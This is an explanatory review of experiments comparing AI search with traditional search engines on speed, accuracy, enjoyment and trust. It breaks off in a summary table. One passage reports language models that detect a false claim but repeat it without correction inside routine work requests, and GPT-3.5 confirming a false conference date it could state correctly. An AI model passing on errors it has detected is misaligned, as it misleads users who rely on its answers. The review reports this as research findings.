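# Generative AI search and traditional search engines: what user studies show about performance, enjoyment and reliance

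## What do these studies compare, and what do they measure?

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which people do the same information tasks with AI search or traditional search. The researchers measure how fast people are, how good their answers are, how much they enjoy the tool and how far they depend on what it tells them. AI search is any tool in which a language model writes the answer to a user's question, whether or not the tool looks up web pages first. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Examples of AI search include ChatGPT and the AI-written answers in Bing and Google. Traditional search returns a ranked list of links with short extracts, and the user works out the answer from the linked pages.

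In August 2026, 77% of American adults said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025 (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Pew Research Center). Fewer people use chatbots, which, unlike the summaries, they have to seek out. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and about four in ten used them to search for information. The companies' worldwide counts are larger but less precise. In May 2026, Google reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries on its results pages (PC Gamer, *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*). In July, its chief executive put AI Mode, its conversational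 search interface, above 1 billion monthly users (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Google's chatbot app, Gemini, passed 1 billion monthly users in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, but one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). The web-traffic firm Similarweb finds that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*).

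### One question, five tools

*ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, 2023) is an early randomised comparison of the two tools. It includes a question from older search research, which asks who the first woman to travel in space was and how old she was at the time. The answer is Valentina Tereshkova, aged 26, and the amount of work needed to find it depends on the tool.

With traditional search, the user first turns the question into a query, perhaps "first woman in space age". The search engine returns about ten links, and the user opens one and reads until they find the name. Finding the age may require a second page, or calculating it from her birth date in March 1937 and her flight in June 1963. The user can make a mistake at each step. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, Google's top result contained the answer, but the article mentioned several names and participants often copied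 the wrong one. However, the user can see where the information comes from and check it against the other links.

Many experiments use a plain list of links as their baseline, which is simpler than a real Google results page. Since 2012, Google has used a database of facts called the Knowledge Graph to show instant answers to some queries, which can save the user a click.

A chatbot that works from training alone takes the question as it stands. Xu and colleagues built theirs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, and it gave the name and age in a sentence or two. The user has no links to choose from or information to combine, but also nothing on the screen to check the answer against. The model generates its reply from patterns in its training text, and a wrong age would look exactly like a right one. A user who doubts the answer can ask again or look elsewhere.

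Retrieval means fetching web pages when the user asks a question, so that the model can base its answer on them and cite them. The user still types a question and reads a written answer, but can now choose to open the cited pages.

Those pages are mostly not the ones that a traditional search would have listed. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 through Google's ordinary results, through AI Overviews and through the model Gemini 2.5 Flash with retrieval switched on. The three gave similar numbers of sources, between about nine and ten per query. To measure overlap they used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages that two lists share divided by the number of different pages in the two lists together:

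$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists are identical, and 0 means they have no pages in common. Although Google makes all three systems, the average score was 0.16 between Gemini and the ordinary results, 0.18 between AI Overviews and the ordinary results, and 0.11 between Gemini and AI Overviews. Moving a participant from a list of links to a chatbot with retrieval therefore changes the evidence they see as well as how it is presented.

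An AI Overview is the AI-written summary that Google places on many ordinary results pages, usually at the top. A user who types a query as in traditional search may therefore get AI search without choosing it. The wording of the query affects how often an Overview appears. Grossman and colleagues got one for 51.5% of a sample of real users' queries, 86.2% of a set of natural-language questions, and 76.5% of the same questions shortened to keywords. The Tereshkova question would probably trigger one. The user can then stop at the summary, open one of its sources, or scroll down to the ordinary links. Adding "-AI" to the query or switching to Google's "Web" tab removes the summary.

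In AI Mode, an AI answer replaces the usual list of results, and the user can ask in full sentences and follow up ("and who was the second?") without starting over. According to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Pichai said in October 2026 that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional searches. In July 2026, Pichai said that Google had joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, so researchers who assign people to "Google" now have to specify which version they mean.

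### Who uses which tool

The researchers randomly assign people to a tool so that age, education, skill and all other traits even out on average between the groups. Comparing people who already like ChatGPT with people who prefer Google would reveal little about the tools, because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of US adults under 50 used ChatGPT, against 28% of older adults.

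Xu and colleagues recruited 112 paid participants through the online platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to a ChatGPT-like or a Google-like tool. After they removed people who failed attention checks, 48 remained in one group and 47 in the other. Random assignment balances groups only on average, and removing people can upset that balance, so they compared the remaining groups on age, gender, education, employment, knowledge of the topics and experience with both kinds of tool. They found no significant differences, but with fewer than fifty people in each group, only a fairly large imbalance would have shown up.

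The study used a between-subjects design, in which each participant uses only one of the tools. This means everyone can answer the same questions, and nobody's opinion of one tool affects their opinion of the other. The drawback is that some people are quicker than others, so a researcher needs many participants to distinguish differences between the tools from differences between the people using them.

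In a within-subjects design, each participant uses every tool, in varied order. The researcher compares each person's results across the tools, so the study needs far fewer participants, and they can say which tool they preferred. But someone who has just found Tereshkova with Google cannot usefully look for her again with ChatGPT, so the researcher needs a second question of equal difficulty, which is hard to guarantee. People also get tired or carry habits from one tool to the next. Varying the order spreads these effects across the tools but doesn't remove them.

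A single study can use both designs. In an experiment with 4,927 US adults, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, compared AI search with traditional search between subjects, and compared different versions of the AI result, such as valid and broken reference links, within subjects. Their equation for the within-subjects part shows where the gain comes from:

$$Y_{iq} = \beta\,\text{Variation}_{iq} + \lambda_i + \eta_q + \epsilon_{iq}$$

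Here *Y* is how much person *i* trusts the answer to query *q*, and *Variation* records which version that person saw. The term λ is a separate constant for each person that controls for how trusting they are in general. The term η is a constant for each query that controls for how much people generally trust answers to it. The remaining noise is ε, and β is the effect the researchers want to estimate.

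Li and Aral also object to the usual comparison, in which one group gets a chatbot and the other a search engine. The two groups see different information, so any difference between them could come from the information rather than the AI. Li and Aral therefore showed both groups identical text, presented to one group as AI search and to the other as traditional search. This isolates the effect of believing that an AI wrote the answer, but participants judged ready-made results and did no searching of their own. Experiments that compare whole tools, like that of Xu and colleagues, are a better guide to what happens when people use one product or the other, but they are less able to explain why it happens.

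Even with random assignment, two groups will differ a little by chance. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of repeated studies. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A difference that is not significant may still be real, especially in a small study, so "no significant difference" does not mean that two tools are equally good.

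### Time, queries and scores

Xu and colleagues measured time in two ways: they asked participants to run a timer, and they used server logs, which automatically recorded queries, replies and clicks. For the Tereshkova question, the timers gave 1.83 minutes with the ChatGPT tool and 3.37 with the Google tool, so Google took not quite twice as long. The logs gave 0.34 and 2.42 minutes, a difference of about seven times.

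Much of the discrepancy probably comes from when timing stopped. In the logs, a ChatGPT session ran from the first query to the model's last reply. For a participant who asked only once, that is little more than the wait for the answer and includes none of the time spent reading it. A Google session ran from the first query to the last click, so it included the time spent scanning results and reading any earlier pages. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the logs undercount time for both tools. The undercount is much larger for ChatGPT, which makes it look faster by comparison. Timers depend on people starting and stopping them honestly, but they do cover both the reading and the writing of the answer.

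Researchers also use the logs to count queries and measure their length, which they take as signs of effort. On the same question, the ChatGPT group averaged 1.55 queries and the Google group 2.13, and the ChatGPT queries were about a third longer. But a single query can mean either that the user found the answer at once or that they stopped looking too early.

Task performance is how correct or complete the final answer is, scored against a key or a rubric. The space question has a simple key, with five points for the name and five for the age. Open tasks need human judges. When Xu and colleagues asked for five websites for booking a flight between Phoenix and Cincinnati, two research assistants independently checked every link and one of the researchers settled disagreements. The result can depend on the rubric. The two groups did equally well when any flight-booking site counted, but the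 Google group did clearly better when the link had to lead to the right route.

### Questionnaires and mental effort

Researchers mostly measure users' thoughts and feelings by asking about them. After the tasks, Xu and colleagues had participants rate statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Perceived usefulness covers whether the tool helped them work quickly and effectively, and ease of use covers whether it was clear and simple to handle. Perceived enjoyment is how pleasant the tool was, apart from how useful it was, and participants rated whether using it was enjoyable, fun and interesting. Satisfaction, which is similar to enjoyment, covers whether they were satisfied with the tool, were pleased to use it and liked it. Chatbots were still new in 2023, so the ratings for "interesting" may partly reflect novelty.

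Using several statements per scale reduces the effect of any one statement's wording, provided that people answer them consistently. Researchers usually check this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as answers to the different statements correlate more strongly. Li and Aral report values above 0.87 for their trust scale.

Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands. In a common questionnaire for it, the NASA Task Load Index, people rate mental demand, effort and frustration, among other things. Some researchers instead use physiological signals, such as pupil size or the brain's electrical activity. Xu and colleagues had only one statement about cognitive load, that the tool was "cognitively demanding", which they included in their measure of ease of use. Their data therefore cannot be used to separate how easy a tool is to operate from how much thinking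 it requires.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, reliance is acting on its answers, and overreliance is accepting an answer when it is wrong. Li and Aral measured trust by asking whether a response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. To measure reliance, researchers have to observe what people do with an answer, and to measure overreliance they need answers known to be wrong. A good test also includes correct answers, because otherwise a participant who rejects everything would seem careful.

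One task in Xu and colleagues' study included the false statement that the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference ran from 7 to 15 December. It ended on the 18th. When the researchers asked the chatbot whether the statement was true, it said yes, and 70.8% of the ChatGPT group marked it as true. The researchers give no matching percentage for the Google group. That group did significantly better on the fact-checking task as a whole, yet average trust was practically the same, at 5.38 out of 7 for ChatGPT and 5.30 for Google.

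Effort explains part of this. In traditional search, users get the answer by reading a source. With a chatbot, reading the source is an extra step, and someone with mild doubts may decide that the answer is good enough without it. Two people who think equally well of their tools can therefore do very different amounts of checking. People may also check advice they trust, as when a patient believes a chatbot but still calls a doctor because the stakes are high. Trust doesn't always follow accuracy either. Li and Aral found that adding reference links to an AI answer raised trust just as much when the links were broken or invented.

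The questionnaires blur the distinction further. The trust scale of Xu and colleagues includes the statement "I fully rely on the answers from the provided tool", which describes behaviour. Participants had been told to use no other tool and not to answer from their own knowledge, so those who agreed with the statement may simply have been describing the rules. The rules affect the 70.8% too. A ChatGPT user who doubted the conference dates could not open a web page, and could check them only by asking the chatbot again in different words. That could work, since ChatGPT gave the correct dates when the researchers asked it directly when the conference took place.

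## What did the first randomised ChatGPT and Google experiment find?

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the ChatGPT group finished sooner than the Google group and enjoyed the work more. The paper's abstract reports "no significant difference in overall task performance", which is correct, but the overall score combines tasks on which the two groups did very differently.

### The tools and the tasks

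Xu and colleagues built look-alike versions of ChatGPT and Google for the two groups to use. The ChatGPT version sent questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the Google version fetched results through Google's search API, which lets other programs request search results.

The Google tool was weaker than the ordinary Google site. Google warns that custom search engines like this one cover only part of its web index and leave out real-time results, personalised results and Oneboxes, which can answer a query directly on the results page. Someone who asked the ordinary site about the first woman in space might have seen her name without opening a page, whereas participants had to find it in an article. The ChatGPT tool was also outdated, since OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers will soon be unable to rebuild the Google half of the experiment, because Google's *Custom Search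 JSON API* is open only to existing customers and closes on 1 January 2027.

As a check, participants rated how conversational their tool was and how much it differed from a traditional search engine. As expected, the ChatGPT group's average was higher, at 5.61 out of 7 compared with 4.64 for the Google group. But 4.64 is strangely high for a list of links. Either some people misread the statements or the Google look-alike did not feel much like Google.

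Everyone did the same three tasks, each worth ten points:

1. Name the first woman to travel in space and give her age at the time, for five points each.
2. List five websites, with links, for booking a flight between Phoenix and Cincinnati, for two points each.
3. Check three statements about the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference and give evidence, for a third of the points each. The statements concerned the dates, how well the agreement met the British government's expectations, and what the US government had proposed.

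The 95 participants who remained after exclusions, all in the United States, produced these averages. The times come from their own timers.

| Task | ChatGPT time (min) | Google time (min) | ChatGPT score | Google score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman in space | 1.83 | 3.37 | 10.00 | 8.19 |
| Five booking sites | 2.40 | 3.61 | 9.81 | 9.74 |
| Three statements | 7.12 | 11.78 | 5.83 | 8.37 |
| All three | 11.35 | 18.75 | 8.55 | 8.77 |

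### How much time did ChatGPT save?

The Google group took 7.40 minutes (65%) longer over the three tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on each task. However, 4.66 of those minutes came from the fact-checking task, where the ChatGPT group gave much worse answers. On the other two tasks combined, the ChatGPT group was 2.74 minutes faster.

The ChatGPT group was also faster in the server logs, and by a wider margin, taking 5.79 minutes against the Google group's 14.95. The logs leave out the time after the last reply or click. Subtracting the log times from the timer times suggests they miss about 5.6 minutes for the ChatGPT group, half of its working time, and 3.8 minutes for the Google group, a fifth of its working time.

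The estimated productivity gain depends heavily on whether it is calculated from the log times or the timers. In *Search vs. AI* (2023), the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen used the log times to calculate that a person could do 10.4 of these task sets an hour with ChatGPT and 4.0 with Google, a gain of 158%. The same calculation with the timers gives 5.3 and 3.2 sets an hour, a gain of 65%. The lower figure is the better guide to how much work people would get done, because they have to read the answer and write it down whichever tool they use.

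ChatGPT users sent an average of 7.36 queries over the three tasks, against 8.13 for Google users, a difference that was not significant. Only the space question showed a clear reduction. ChatGPT users averaged 1.30 queries on the booking task, against 1.65 for Google users, and slightly more on the fact-checking task, 4.51 against 4.35. So ChatGPT users saved time mostly between queries, when Google users were scanning results and reading pages.

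The ChatGPT queries were also longer, about three times as long as the Google queries on average and four times as long on the fact-checking task. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the conversational style that a chatbot encourages. On the fact-checking task, a simpler reason may be that participants pasted in the whole statement and asked whether it was true. This is easy to do, but it includes any mistake in the statement in the question.

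### A win, a tie and a loss

Every ChatGPT user got full marks on the space question. The Google group's average of 8.19 corresponds to 17 wrong answers out of 94, counting the name and the age separately, so between 9 and 17 of the 47 people made a mistake. Google users could have been misled by the several names in the top result or, as Nielsen points out, by the many American websites that discuss the first American woman in space, who was a different person.

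The two groups did about equally well on the booking task under the main scoring rule, both scoring close to full marks. ChatGPT users did clearly worse on the fact-checking task, judging 84 of 144 statements correctly (an average of 1.75 out of three per person), while Google users judged 118 of 141 correctly (an average of 2.5).

The overall result is the average of the three differences, with ChatGPT's score minus Google's in each case:

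$$\frac{1.81 + 0.07 - 2.54}{3} = -0.22$$

The gap of 0.22 points on a ten-point scale is small, and the test statistic that Xu and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to +0.3. The data therefore rule out a large overall advantage for either tool on these tasks, but 95 people are too few to detect a small one.

The overall result depends on the choice of tasks. If other look-up questions and fact-checks produced the same gaps as the ones in the study, a test with two look-up questions and one fact-check would put ChatGPT ahead by 0.36 points, and a test with one look-up question and two fact-checks would put it behind by 1.09. Neither mix is more correct than the other. A person who mostly looks up names and dates would benefit from ChatGPT's strength, while a journalist checking claims would run into its weakness.

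The scoring rule matters even more. In the main analysis, any working link to a flight-booking site earned its two points. Most of the ChatGPT group's links led to the sites' homepages, while the Google group's links led to flights between Phoenix and Cincinnati, which is what the task had asked for. When Xu and colleagues required the link to match the route, the averages fell to 5.00 for ChatGPT and 8.88 for Google. They report this stricter score separately and leave it out of the total. Putting it in gives:

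$$\frac{1.81 - 3.88 - 2.54}{3} \approx -1.54$$

If a homepage doesn't count as a correct link, ChatGPT's average drops from 8.55 to 6.94, and Google's from 8.77 to 8.48. Judging by the published test statistics for the separate tasks, a gap this large would be statistically significant. The 95 participants' answers therefore show either no difference or a clear advantage for Google, depending on whether homepages count.

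There are arguments for both rules. A homepage is still useful, because a traveller can type the two cities into it in a few seconds. But part of ChatGPT's time advantage on this task may come from leaving that step to the traveller. Nielsen also suspects that the task favoured Google, because it asked for a list of websites, which is what a search engine produces.

ChatGPT may have given less specific links than Google because GPT-3.5 Turbo was working from its training alone. It could reproduce the addresses of well-known booking sites but could not look up the current page for a particular route. AI search tools that can open web pages don't have this limitation, so the result is weak evidence about them. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that Google's links were more specific because its users have to type specific keywords. This seems less likely, because in their own data the ChatGPT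 queries on this task were three times as long as the Google queries.

### The false date

More than half of the ChatGPT group's 60 mistakes on the fact-checking task were about the statement with the false conference date, which the chatbot confirmed. Of the group's 48 people, 34 (70.8%) marked it "True". The Google group made only 23 mistakes across all three statements. Even if all 23 were about the date, 49% of the group would have got it wrong, and the real share was probably a good deal lower.

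The chatbot gave the right dates when the researchers asked for them directly, so it did not simply lack the information. A language model generates its reply from the text it is given, and the true-or-false question contained a specific, plausible but wrong date. For the third statement, the chatbot's answers varied when the researchers repeated the same question, and even when it called the statement incorrect, it failed to give the right percentage for the emission cuts.

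Xu and colleagues describe the 70.8% as overreliance and say that participants often lacked diligence. The users did accept a wrong answer, which fits overreliance. Their lack of diligence is less certain, because the ChatGPT group sent as many queries on this task as the Google group, about one and a half per statement, and the rules let them check only by asking the chatbot again. In the paper's December 2023 revision, the researchers add that a strong belief in the accuracy of search results can make ChatGPT less effective, which suggests that users' attitudes also played some part.

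Nielsen put the same question to GPT-4 in August 2023, and it rejected the statement and gave the correct dates. He concluded that ChatGPT would have beaten Google on accuracy if the study had used the newer model. If all 34 people had received and copied the right answer, the ChatGPT group's score on the task would have risen from 5.83 to 8.19, almost level with Google's 8.37, and its overall average would have been 9.33, above Google's 8.77. But under the stricter rule for flight links, ChatGPT would still have trailed by about 0.75 points. Nielsen also reports only a single reply to one of the three statements, which is weak evidence because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave different answers to the same question.

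Later tests bear out the improvement for questions of this simple form. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight newer models 300 false claims. When a claim appeared on its own, the models corrected it between 80% and 99% of the time. The researchers then placed the same claims inside routine work requests, which described a task, specified the output and discouraged extra comments. Correction rates fell for every model:

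| Model | Claim on its own | Claim inside a work request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The test in the second column is probably harsher than everyday use, since Chen and colleagues tried up to ten requests for each claim and the requests discouraged the comments needed for a correction. Still, the pattern resembles the one from 2023. In Qwen3.5-9B, a small model they could examine internally, the signs of surprise at the false words were nearly the same whether or not the model then corrected them. The model seems to have detected the error but left it out of the reply, much as GPT-3.5 could give the right conference dates but did not use them to reject the wrong ones.

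So a participant who asked one of these newer models whether the Copenhagen statement was true would probably get the right answer, but if they asked for a short briefing on "the summit of 7 to 15 December", the model might still repeat the wrong date.

### What did participants think of the tools?

After the tasks, both groups rated their tool on the seven-point scales that the first section described.

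| Scale | ChatGPT | Google | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information quality | 5.90 | 4.62 | Yes |
| Enjoyment | 5.87 | 4.74 | Yes |
| Usefulness | 6.19 | 5.30 | Yes |
| Satisfaction | 6.06 | 5.27 | Yes |
| Ease of use | 6.00 | 5.57 | No |
| Trust | 5.38 | 5.30 | No |

The enjoyment gap between the ChatGPT and Google groups was 1.12 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.7 based on the published test statistic. Even the low end would be a noticeable difference on a seven-point scale. The Google group's rating of 4.74 was still above the midpoint of 4, so the group did not dislike its tool. The tasks may have widened the gap, because all three had fixed answers that participants were paid to find. People who browse for pleasure or want to compare several views might feel differently about getting a single reply.

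The largest gap was in ratings of information quality, which seems odd given the fact-checking scores, because the group that had received more false information rated its information higher. The questionnaire's wording explains much of this. Participants rated how far they agreed that the responses contained a lot of useless information, that there was too much information, and that what they were looking for did not seem to be available. Xu and colleagues then reversed the scores so that disagreement counted as high quality. A short, confident, wrong answer would score well on all three statements. The scale measures how relevant and uncluttered the responses seemed, so participants could rate them highly without considering whether the information was true.

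The difference in ease of use between the two groups came close to statistical significance. Nielsen finds it remarkable that Google did no better here, given how much longer people had been using it. Participants across both groups rated their experience with search engines at 4.98, while the ChatGPT group rated its earlier experience with ChatGPT at 2.83. The simple tasks may have helped ChatGPT, since participants could do well by typing in the question unchanged. The result may not apply to tasks that require users to correct a chatbot several times.

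Trust was almost equal, probably because most of the ChatGPT group never noticed the false date.

### Does ChatGPT even out differences in education?

In the first version of the paper, from July 2023, Xu and colleagues also concluded that ChatGPT evens out performance between people with different amounts of education. Google users with more education generally did better on the space question and the fact-checking task, while ChatGPT users did about equally well whatever their education. Nielsen repeated the claim under the heading "AI as Egalitarian Catalyst", though he called the evidence weaker than in earlier research on AI and skill gaps. The abstract of the December 2023 revision, which also covers a second experiment with both tools, no longer includes this claim.

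The experiment had too few participants to support the finding that people with doctorates did equally well with either tool on the space question. The researchers sorted participants into five education categories, from no college to a doctorate, which leaves an average of nine or ten people per category in each group, and probably fewer with doctorates. In a category of nine, one person who copied the wrong name and therefore the wrong age would lower the average by 1.1 points, so one or two participants could easily account for the finding.

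The space question was also too easy with ChatGPT. Every ChatGPT user scored ten out of ten, so the question could not show whether education still makes a difference when people use a chatbot, and more participants would not have fixed this. On the fact-checking task, ChatGPT users did worse than Google users at every level of education. Their scores were similar across education levels because better-educated ChatGPT users did not have the advantage that better-educated Google users had. The booking task showed no clear differences by education with either tool.

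A proper test needs a larger sample, a task on which education makes a difference, and a direct estimate of how much the tool changes the education gap. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran one with 1,174 adults in Argentina, 520 with less education and 654 with more. Participants had to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution, and a random half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The researchers estimated this equation:

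$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 H_i + \beta_2 T_i + \beta_3 (H_i \times T_i) + u_i$$

Here *Y* is person *i*'s score, *H* is 1 for people with more education and 0 for the others, *T* is 1 for people with access to the assistant, and *u* is noise. The education gap without AI, β₁, was 0.548 standard deviations. Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations among people with less education (β₂) and by 0.834 among those with more. The change in the gap when everyone has AI, β₃, is therefore about −0.41, which shrinks the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139. Unlike on the space question, the narrowing did not come from everyone reaching full marks, because scores in the AI group were still spread out.

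An earlier experiment of similar size found no such levelling. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*No Great Equalizer*, 2023) gave 1,041 British adults three text tasks, encouraging about half to use ChatGPT and telling the rest to avoid generative AI. ChatGPT raised the quality of answers on every task, by 0.41 to 0.92 standard deviations, but the differences between education groups did not narrow. A likely reason, according to Cruces and colleagues, is that education made no difference to scores in the British sample even without AI, so there was no gap to narrow.

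The Argentine result makes it plausible that AI helps less-educated people more when a task requires analysis and polished writing. It does not support the claim about search, because participants in Argentina had all the facts they needed in a report attached to the email, and neither experiment assigned the comparison group to a search engine. Finding the right page among ten links and noticing that an article names several women are different skills from writing a good reply to a manager.

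## Is AI search faster, and are the answers as good?

People finished sooner with AI search in the experiment by Xu and colleagues and in most later ones, but they took longer in two experiments from 2026. Accuracy varies more than speed, from much better with AI search to somewhat worse, and depends heavily on the task.

### Experiments in which AI search was faster

*A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 1,500 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned each person to ChatGPT or Google and asked them to pick the best of three smartphones or three theme parks, using criteria they were given. Participants could also open other websites, and a custom browser recorded their activity. The ChatGPT users were faster and more often right. Their advantage was largest on the theme parks, where the information was harder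 to find. According to the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, 59% of ChatGPT users chose the right park, against 39% of Google users. If about 375 people did each combination of tool and task, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from roughly 13 to 27 percentage points.

The Google result is worse than it looks. Someone who picks one of three parks at random is right a third of the time. Suppose that a share *f* of the group worked out the answer and everyone else guessed. The share who were right, *p*, is then

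$$p = f + \frac{1-f}{3}, \quad\text{so}\quad f = \frac{3p-1}{2}$$

By this estimate, nearly four in ten ChatGPT users worked out the answer, compared with fewer than one in ten Google users. The assumption is crude, since a misleading web page can make people less likely to be right than if they had guessed, but the estimate suggests that most of the Google group got almost nothing useful from their search. Kaiser and colleagues presented these results in April 2025, so they tested a version of ChatGPT that is now old.

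AI search was also faster in two other experiments. In *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people were faster with Bing Chat than with ordinary Bing. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), AI search roughly halved the time people spent on a car-choice task.

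People can also finish sooner without having found the answer. For a 2026 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Khodakov, in *Comparing User Behavior in Information Retrieval Using Traditional Search Engines and LLMs*, randomly assigned 28 people, mostly undergraduates, to one of two tools. Half used DuckDuckGo, a search engine that lets the researcher switch off all its AI features, and half used xAI's model Grok 4.3 with retrieval. Everyone had up to ten minutes for each of two tasks:

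1. Identify a student who had won a little-known thesis prize, then give the title of the thesis and say where a supervisor later published a paper that drew on it.
2. Name the diseases of the apples in three photographs.

The Grok users took 442 seconds on the first task, and the DuckDuckGo users took 566. On the second task, the times were 337 and 505 seconds. The real gaps may be larger, because some DuckDuckGo users reached the 600-second limit before finishing.

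Few answers were correct. Each task had two questions, and the Grok and DuckDuckGo groups each gave 28 answers per task. On the thesis task, each group gave one correct answer. On the apple task, the Grok group gave three and the DuckDuckGo group none. If the tools were equally good, all three correct answers would still come from the same group about 22% of the time, so these results don't show that either tool was more accurate. Khodakov reaches the same conclusion and attributes it to the difficulty of the tasks.

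A study of English-test preparation had more favourable results for AI search, but its design was weaker. In *Search in Transition* (Rahman, Hossen and colleagues, 2026), 20 university students, mainly from one university in Dhaka, did seven tasks such as summarising a passage, correcting grammar and drafting a short essay. Two raters scored the work. Students who used only AI tools such as ChatGPT scored 88% in 24 minutes, those who used only a search engine scored 80% in 31 minutes, and those who alternated between the two scored 90% in 35 minutes.

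The researchers grouped the students by the tools they had chosen rather than assigning tools, so those who checked one tool against another may just have been careful students. The groups are also very small. Twenty students in four groups (the fourth switched freely between tools) makes about five per group, and one student who scored 40 points below the others would lower the average of a group of five by eight points, which is the whole gap between AI and search. Rahman and colleagues report no significance test for these figures. In *Rethinking Search* (2025), a similar study of academic problem solving, students again took the least time with GPT alone (about 19 minutes), longer with Google alone (24) and longest with both (30), and those who used both were again the most accurate.

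### Experiments in which AI search was slower or less accurate

Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models*, studied 80 students who searched in 40 pairs. The partners sat in separate rooms and communicated through Slack, a workplace chat program. Every pair researched four topics, including air pollution and Romantic music, and used a different tool for each:

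- Google, which each partner searched alone before reporting back in the chat.
- A plugin that posted a list of search results into the chat.
- An AI agent that answered from its training alone.
- An AI agent that read the conversation, retrieved web pages and wrote an answer with sources, sometimes after asking a clarifying question.

The pairs had up to 20 minutes to search and talk. Each student then had ten minutes to work alone on a written report of at least 500 words.

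Sessions lasted 16.05 minutes on average with Google, 17.51 with the plugin, 19.28 with the agent without retrieval and 20.48 with the retrieval agent. The measure could make Google look faster than it was. Gong and colleagues stopped timing when the partners stopped exchanging messages, so any time a Google user spent reading a web page after the last message would not count. Still, the pairs with the retrieval agent used all their time, and 23 of the 80 students complained in interviews that it was slow.

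The students nevertheless rated both agents as less work than Google, with less mental demand, clicking, time pressure and effort, although they did not rate their own performance significantly higher. They also found it easier to share information, because both partners could see every question and answer in the chat. With the agents, partners passed on fewer sources and discussed answers more. Pairs using the agent without retrieval exchanged 39 messages per task, compared with 28 for pairs using Google. Google pairs sent each other nearly 12 web links per task, while pairs using the retrieval agent sent about one.

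The reports were slightly less detailed after AI search. On a seven-point scale for relevant and specific content, they averaged 4.56 with Google, 4.48 with the plugin, 4.21 with the agent without retrieval and 4.24 with the agent with retrieval. Scores for how well the reports connected their facts followed the same pattern. The gaps are small, and Gong and colleagues do not mark them as significant. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, graded the reports, and it may score detail differently from a teacher.

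Some of the extra detail in the Google reports came from copying. Of the 30-character sequences in those reports, 39% also appeared in another pair's report on the same topic, compared with less than 1% for the agent without retrieval. Gong and colleagues had also limited the length of the agents' replies to suit a group chat, which left students less text to copy. With an ordinary chatbot that had no such limit, the reports might have been as detailed as those written with Google.

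Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, also found that a chatbot took longer, though they compared it with the filters of a ticket website rather than a search engine. Residents of New York and New Jersey searched a catalogue of several thousand real events in New York City for the one they most wanted to attend. One group had menus for date and event type plus a keyword box, a second had only a chatbot that retrieved events from the same catalogue, and a third had the menus plus a search box that ran on a language model. Some participants won tickets to the event they picked, which gave everyone a reason to choose well.

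The chatbot group spent 26% more time than the others and chose events they valued less. The valuations came from a procedure that rewards people for stating what a ticket is really worth to them. People with both menus and AI valued their chosen event about 22% more than people with the chatbot alone, but about the same as people with ordinary filters.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir, 2024) measured how accurate people's answers were within a fixed time. Students had two minutes to mark the location of a Google Street View scene on a world map, for up to 5,000 points. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to Bing or to Bing Chat, which combined a ChatGPT model with web search, and excluded five who never used their tool. Over six rounds, the Bing group averaged 3,189 points and the Bing Chat group 2,725.

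The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). The statistical model that Wazzan and colleagues describe has a term for each round but none for each person, so it treats six guesses by one player as if they came from six different players. Some people are better at this game than others, and ignoring that usually makes a result look more certain than it is. The two groups also scored about the same in the first four rounds, and most of the gap came from the last two. The result is decent evidence that Bing Chat did not help players, but weaker evidence that it made them do worse.

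The table shows AI search relative to the tool without AI.

| Study | AI tool | Task | Time | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues | ChatGPT | Choose one of three theme parks | Shorter | 20 points more accurate |
| Khodakov | Grok 4.3 with retrieval | Trace a thesis | 22% shorter | 1 correct in each group |
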